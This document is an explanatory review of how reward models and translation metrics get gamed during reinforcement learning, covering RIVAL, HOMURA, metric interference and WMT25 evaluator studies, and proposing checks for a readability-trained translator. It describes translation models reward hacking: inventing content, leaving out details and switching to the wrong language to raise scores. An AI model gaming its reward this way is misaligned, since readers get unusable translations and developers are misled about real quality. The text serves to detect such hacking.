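Many reward models learn from the starting model's outputs and stay fixed while the policy changes. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail, using work at the Chinese video company Bilibili on translating informal subtitles into English. The reward model learned to score GPT-4o's translations above those of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and was right 99.5% of the time.

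The researchers then trained Qwen against this reward model with GRPO. The reward rose steadily, but Qwen began to add things to its translations that nobody had said in the video. According to GPT-4o's own ratings, the gap between Qwen's translations and GPT-4o's narrowed at first and then widened. The reward model had been trained only on Qwen's original mistakes, not the new ones.

The reward model's 99.5% accuracy is weak evidence that it can judge whether a translation is faithful. Two models usually differ in style as well as quality, so a reward model can tell their translations apart by style alone.

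RIVAL alternates between training the two models. The reward model r learns to widen the gap between the scores of the current policy's translations and those of a stronger translator, and the policy π learns to close it:

min over r, max over π: average r(policy's translations) − average r(stronger translations)

After each round, the policy translates the source texts again, and the reward model trains on these new outputs. If the policy has started inventing content, the reward model learns from the new examples to treat invented content as a feature of weak translations. The researchers also mix in some outputs from earlier rounds, so that the reward model continues to penalize old mistakes, and they keep a KL limit on the policy.

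| Subtitles, Chinese to English | GPT-4o rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| GRPO, original reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| GRPO, after one retraining | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| GRPO, after two retrainings | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Before retraining, the method did worse than imitation, and after one retraining it did better. A second retraining lowered GPT-4o's rating, although the CometKiwi score kept rising. Li and colleagues suspect that a reward based only on comparisons leaves the model too free to move in a wrong direction.

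One remedy is to have the reward model also predict each translation's BLEU score. In tests on WMT data for English to Chinese, two retrainings without the BLEU prediction left BLEU at 30.14, below the untrained model's 31.50. With the prediction, BLEU reached 39.39, and CometKiwi was also slightly higher. This version was not tested on the subtitles, which had no human references, so it isn't clear that it would have prevented the second-round decline there.

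Repeated training also affected languages outside the training data. English-to-German BLEU fell from 27.23 to 26.44, 25.70 and 25.25 over the three rounds. Imitation lowered it more, to 22.16.

GPT-4o supplied the stronger translations and also rated the results on subtitles, so part of the improvement may be that the translations sound more like GPT-4o. The reward model is also still fixed within each round, so the policy can learn to exploit a new weakness before the next retraining.

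Nobody has tried this approach on a readability score. TRank would be a natural candidate because it was trained only on pairs of English articles and could also be trained on pairs in which an English answer should score lower than a Chinese one. A formula like jReadability can't be retrained this way, so its makers would have to change the formula or restrict the texts it accepts.

### Translating back to check the content

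Dubbing poses much the same problem as readability, because a translation has to fit the time available and the easiest way to shorten it is to leave things out. Another Bilibili team (Cui, Yu and colleagues, *HOMURA*, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate Chinese subtitles within a syllable limit. English translations had to have 0.8 to 0.9 times as many syllables as the Chinese, while leading models given no length instruction averaged about 1.3 to 1.4 times as many.

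Half of the reward depended on length and half on quality. To check the content, DeepSeek-V3 translated the output back into Chinese, and another model measured how similar the result was to the original. If the English leaves out the time of a meeting, the time will be missing from the back-translation, and any detail the English invents will usually appear there.

However, back-translation can't detect output in the wrong language. A German translation may be translated back into Chinese as accurately as an English one, and an untranslated copy matches the source perfectly. Cui and colleagues therefore also had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether the output was grammatical, readable and consistently in the right language.

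In another version, one model reasons through the back-translation and the quality check, then gives a single score of 1 or 0. People rated the accuracy and completeness of the English translations, and the table gives the average of the two ratings.

| Method | Within the length limit | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no length instruction | 23.2% | 4.98 |
| GPT-5, told to be brief | 53.6% | 4.65 |
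| GPT-5, best of several candidates | 67.2% | 4.75 |
| HOMURA, separate quality scores | 86.3% | 4.87 |
| HOMURA, reasoning model | 89.6% | 4.89 |

This is the best evidence that training can optimize strongly for one goal without sacrificing content, because people rather than metrics judged the result. The training used no KL penalty, so only the reward discouraged the model from losing content. The human ratings cover only English, though the team also trained models for German and Spanish.

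The reward still gives the same score, 0.5, to an output that meets the length limit but fails the quality check and to a perfect translation that is much too long. Giving credit for length only when the content passes would remove this tie.

The team also tested the limits of compression by removing the lower limit on length and rewarding ever shorter translations. The translations settled at about 0.49 times the syllable count of the source. The content check slowed the loss of information but did not stop it, and the share of translations that kept all the main events of the source fell from 91% at the normal limit to 81%.

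The researchers call this point a "compression wall", beyond which meaning collapses, but their figures don't clearly show a collapse. When they set a target of 0.3 to 0.4, the model ended at 0.56, and 82% of translations kept all the main events.

Back-translation can also hide an error if the model doing it has access to the original. In one example, a Chinese speaker mentions unfamiliar ships, and the English has "strange ships". The reasoning model first translates this back as odd ships, then offers "unfamiliar ships" as an alternative and accepts the translation as fully consistent. "Strange" can have either meaning, so the decision is defensible, but a model with access to the original may choose whichever back-translation matches it. The version with separate scores avoids this because DeepSeek-V3 translates back from the output alone.

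*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one model to translate in both directions and scores the back-translation against the source with chrF++. This needs no second translator, which helps with languages that few models translate well. But the model could get a perfect score by copying the source in both directions, and two mistakes that cancel each other out would also go unpenalized. A separate, fixed back-translator makes the second problem less likely, since it doesn't learn to undo the model's particular mistakes.

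## How can a real gain be told from a hacked one?

A higher score on the training metric can't show that translation improved, because training raises that score whether or not the translations get better. Any metric's score reflects both translation quality and the metric's own errors, so training for high scores also favors translations that the metric overrates.

Suppose that quality and the metric's errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. If a developer picks translations that score 10 points above average, about 5 of those points will come from quality and the other 5 from error.

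A second metric whose errors were as large as the first's but unrelated to them would show the true gain of 5 points. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would show 7.5. So a second metric is a good check only if it makes different mistakes, which is unlikely if both metrics were trained on the same human ratings or started from the same language model.

### Metric interference

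*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to build a system and to evaluate it. The paper studies two uses of metrics that are simpler than reinforcement learning.

The first experiment used small Gemma models trained on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. The examples were chosen either at random or for having the best scores on CometKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET, all used without references. For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's top-rated examples scored best on that metric. In the other three directions, the model trained on CometKiwi's top-rated examples scored best on all three metrics, so interference did not always decide the result.

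In the second experiment, a translation model called Tower wrote 20 candidates for each source text, and the researchers used one metric to choose among them, by the same method as Amrhein and Sennrich. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
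| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. It also raised CometKiwi, so using CometKiwi as the independent check would have seemed to confirm the gain. COMET and BLEURT did not rise together in this translation direction, but in the other three, choosing with either one raised the other.

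A fall in chrF may only mean that the wording is further from the reference. To separate interference from ordinary improvement, Pombal and colleagues also compared Tower with a version ten times its size, without using a metric to choose outputs. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When COMET was used to choose the outputs, the share fell to about 63%, and where the two metrics disagreed, COMET usually showed the better result. Translations whose chrF stayed the same gained almost two COMET points on average, which would normally suggest a clear improvement.

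The researchers found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT24, though they show it in a plot and don't say how much agreement fell. Unbabel's entry in that competition had used COMET to choose its outputs, and it led the automatic rankings but not the human one.

Language models that act as judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used one, Prometheus 2, to choose Chinese-to-English translations. The average Prometheus 2 rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Scores from a second judge, InstructScore, rose by 1.21 points when InstructScore chose the translations, but by only 0.08 when Prometheus 2 did.

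*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system in which language models compare candidates in pairs and vote for the best. A high score from another language model would be weak evidence that such a system had improved.

Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be weaker when a metric shapes a model's training than when it chooses the final outputs. They did not test reinforcement learning, where thousands of updates can push a model far from its starting behaviour. In the run where MetricX was the only reward, 92% of outputs ended up in the wrong language, which suggests that the effect can be very strong.

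### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that estimates what COMET scores would be without interference and needs no human ratings. They scored translations from a system that had not used COMET, then trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict each COMET score from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. For the affected system, they replaced the real COMET scores with the model's predictions.

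They tested the correction on WMT24, using pairs of systems that included Unbabel's entry. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how confidently people and a metric prefer one system to another:

Agreement = average of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Each p is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the first system is better than the second. Perfect agreement gives 1.

| Score used to rank systems | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
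|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made almost no difference overall and helped slightly with strong systems, but it lowered agreement for one language pair, English to Ukrainian, from 0.814 to 0.715. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from many systems reached 0.866, but the researchers found it by trying several combinations on the same test data.

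No other single metric beat COMET here, even though Unbabel had optimised for COMET, so switching metrics is not enough by itself.

MintAdjust would probably also miss a new kind of failure. A random forest's predictions are averages of scores from its training data. If that data contained no English answers to requests for Japanese, the forest would have no examples of how low such answers should score.

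### How reliable are the metrics themselves?

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 automatic evaluators with human ratings in 16 language pairs. Two of the evaluators were deliberately given incomplete input, one only the translation and the other only the source. This table covers the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

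| Evaluator | Agreement on systems | Same, without metric-tuned systems | Agreement on single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reference | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| COMET | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| Translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Source only | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

The evaluator that saw only the source had no information about the translations, so its score of 0.509 is roughly what a useless metric would get. CometKiwi scored barely higher than that, and lower than the evaluator that never saw the source. GPT-4.1 was the best of these at ranking systems. But a reward used in GRPO must rank translations of a single passage, and GPT-4.1 did that worse than chrF.

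The middle column leaves out translation systems that developers had probably tuned on automatic metrics. Without them, COMET's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. Agreement rose even more for the evaluator given only translations, although developers are unlikely to have tuned systems on it. That evaluator is built on the same language model as COMET and was also trained on WMT ratings, so interference seems to have spread to a related metric. The tuned systems may have differed in other ways too, but Lavie and colleagues still advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

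*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), a report by the translation competition's organisers, warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that use metrics to choose outputs, and gives precedence to the later human ranking.

Where Lavie and colleagues could compare the same evaluator with and without a reference, the reference improved the results. MetricX's agreement on systems rose from 0.681 to 0.727 with a reference. But a poor reference can lower agreement. Agreement for chrF was 0.15 lower in language pairs where people had ranked the reference below many machine translations than in pairs where they had ranked it first. For COMET, the difference was only 0.04.

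chrF's strong result is hard to reconcile with its poor one in the MintAdjust test. That test included only comparisons with one system, whose wording may have differed from the references without being wrong. WMT25 also used harder texts, longer passages and more languages. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why simple metrics did so well.

The evaluators were often bad at spotting useless translations. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic, or mixed other languages into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. The researchers measured how well each evaluator identified translations that a person had rated below 10 out of 100, using F1, a score that falls with both missed failures and false alarms.

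| Evaluator | Serbian | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% |
| COMET | 42% | 30% |
| chrF | 17% | 36% |

These figures overstate how well the metrics perform, because the researchers set each metric's cut-off using the same human ratings. The Serbian result for chrF is odd, since Latin text should share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. Whatever the reason, it shows that word or character overlap can't replace a direct check of language and script.

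WMT25 also included translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. QE metrics often gave them high scores, which is another reason to check for added content separately.

### An evaluation for a readability-trained translator

The developer should first measure the share of outputs that a language identifier recognises as the requested language. The developer should also run the identifier on human translations to find its false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flags 15% of human Japanese translations and flags 30% of a model's outputs, only about 18% of those outputs are actually in the wrong language, assuming it catches every real case.

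Next, the developer should compare the length of each translation with that of its own reference, using only outputs that pass the language check, because token counts depend on the language. The developer should look at the spread of the length ratios, because the average is exactly right even if half the outputs are 40% too short and half are 40% too long. Very long outputs may contain English notes like Sarashina's, which a language identifier can miss. Very short ones may have lost content, though a good simplification can be short too.

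The overlap metric chrF is a useful third check, and it suits Japanese because it doesn't need spaces between words. A model trained for readability should use different words from an ordinary reference, so a moderate fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse. References written in plain Japanese would make the comparison fairer.

The fourth measurement is fidelity, scored with a metric as different as possible from the reward. COMET is a poor choice for a model trained on BLEURT, because Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the two. CometKiwi's correlation with BLEURT was only 0.47, but a low correlation can also mean that a metric is inaccurate, as CometKiwi was at WMT25. An entailment check in both directions would differ more from the reward and would show whether content was added or lost. Zouhar and colleagues recommend scoring empty and wrong-language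 outputs as zero before averaging.

The scoring software must also stay the same between tests. Zouhar and colleagues scored one set of Chinese translations with two versions of the COMET package and got 0.911 with the old version and 0.862 with the new one. A developer who changed versions between tests could mistake the difference for a large change in translation quality.

Even when the same software computes the scores, small differences between them mean little. Lavie and colleagues estimate that systems must differ by about 2.8 points on chrF, or 0.017 on COMET, before there is an 80% chance that human ratings will show a significant difference. A chrF difference of 0.66 is usually statistically significant on the metric, so a result can easily pass a significance test without mattering to readers. These cut-offs come from a mix of ordinary systems and may be too low for a system trained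 on the metric.

The developer should measure readability only after these checks, and only for outputs in the right language. The scores before and after training should cover the same source sentences. Otherwise, a model could appear to improve by switching to English on the hardest sentences, which would remove them from the average.

People should rate fidelity and readability separately. Raters who know both languages can compare the translation's meaning with the source. Readers from the intended audience can then judge how easy the translation is to read. They shouldn't see the source, because knowing what a text is supposed to say makes it easier to follow. For an evacuation notice, it would be even better to ask these readers when they must leave.

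The results of human evaluation depend on what raters are asked to do. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that the ranking of automatic metrics changed completely when the human scores came from marked errors instead of the original WMT ratings. At WMT25, most raters marked errors without naming their type and gave one overall score from 0 to 100. In two language pairs, raters also labelled each error by type, which is more useful here because it separates lost meaning from awkward wording.

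A small random sample can reveal common failures. If 3% of outputs share a fault, 100 randomly chosen outputs have about a 95% chance of including at least one with that fault. The WMT25 organisers instead had people rate the passages that systems translated most differently. This makes differences between systems easier to detect, but it would give a misleading estimate of how common a failure is.

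The results that Liu and colleagues report for LLaMAX, before and after training with their full reward, show how several measures can support one another. All but spBLEU give wrong-language output the worst possible score:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (closer to zero is better) | −7.42 | −5.40 |
| xCOMET | 64.97 | 71.34 |
| spBLEU | 17.27 | 19.49 |
| Gemini judge | 57.25 | 67.03 |

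MetricX is the weakest evidence of a real gain because it also supplied part of the reward, although in the evaluation it used a reference translation. The rise in spBLEU is harder to attribute to interference, and native speakers also preferred the trained model in the two translation directions tested.

### A readability gain of 0.2 that isn't real

Suppose a model translates 1,000 English sentences into Japanese. Before training, every output is in Japanese. After training, 300 are in English, and the average readability score has risen from 0.50 to 0.70. BLEURT scores the English outputs 0.13 lower than the Japanese ones they replaced, which is close to the penalty in the readability experiments.

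| Sentences | Readability before | Readability after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 still in Japanese | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 300 now in English | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| All 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The entire readability gain of 0.20 comes from the 300 sentences that the model stopped translating. The Japanese has not become any easier to read. This is not visible in the averages, which look like a good trade because BLEURT falls by only 0.04 and the reward rises by 0.16.

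Removing the English outputs from only the second average makes the score appear to rise by 0.08, from 0.50 for all the original translations to 0.58 for the remaining 700. Those 700 sentences already scored 0.58 before training, so comparing the same sentences before and after shows no gain.

Counting the English outputs as zero lowers the final BLEURT average from 0.61 to 0.46, so the measured loss of fidelity is large instead of small. chrF would also reveal the problem. If the model had scored 30 on average and the English outputs now score close to zero, the average would fall by about 9 points to 21, far more than the 2.8 points that usually matter to human raters.

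### What an overall judge score hides

Suppose a language-model judge compares this model's outputs with those from before training. It rejects all 300 English outputs but prefers 504 of the 700 Japanese ones, perhaps because they sound smoother. The new model wins 50.4% of comparisons, which looks like no change, although 30% of its outputs are useless to someone who reads only Japanese. A win rate gives a slight improvement in style the same weight as a complete failure to translate.

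An overall score also depends on how much weight the judge gives each quality. If training raises the ease score by 30 points and lowers the meaning score by 20, the overall score rises whenever ease has more than 40% of the weight. A language model told to consider both qualities has no fixed weights and may balance them differently from one text to another. GPT-4o-mini judged accuracy and ease together in the readability experiments, so its win rates can't show which of the two improved.

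With separate ratings for readability and fidelity, the developer can openly decide how much fidelity to give up for readability. A 20-point drop in fidelity might be acceptable in a film review but not in an evacuation notice.
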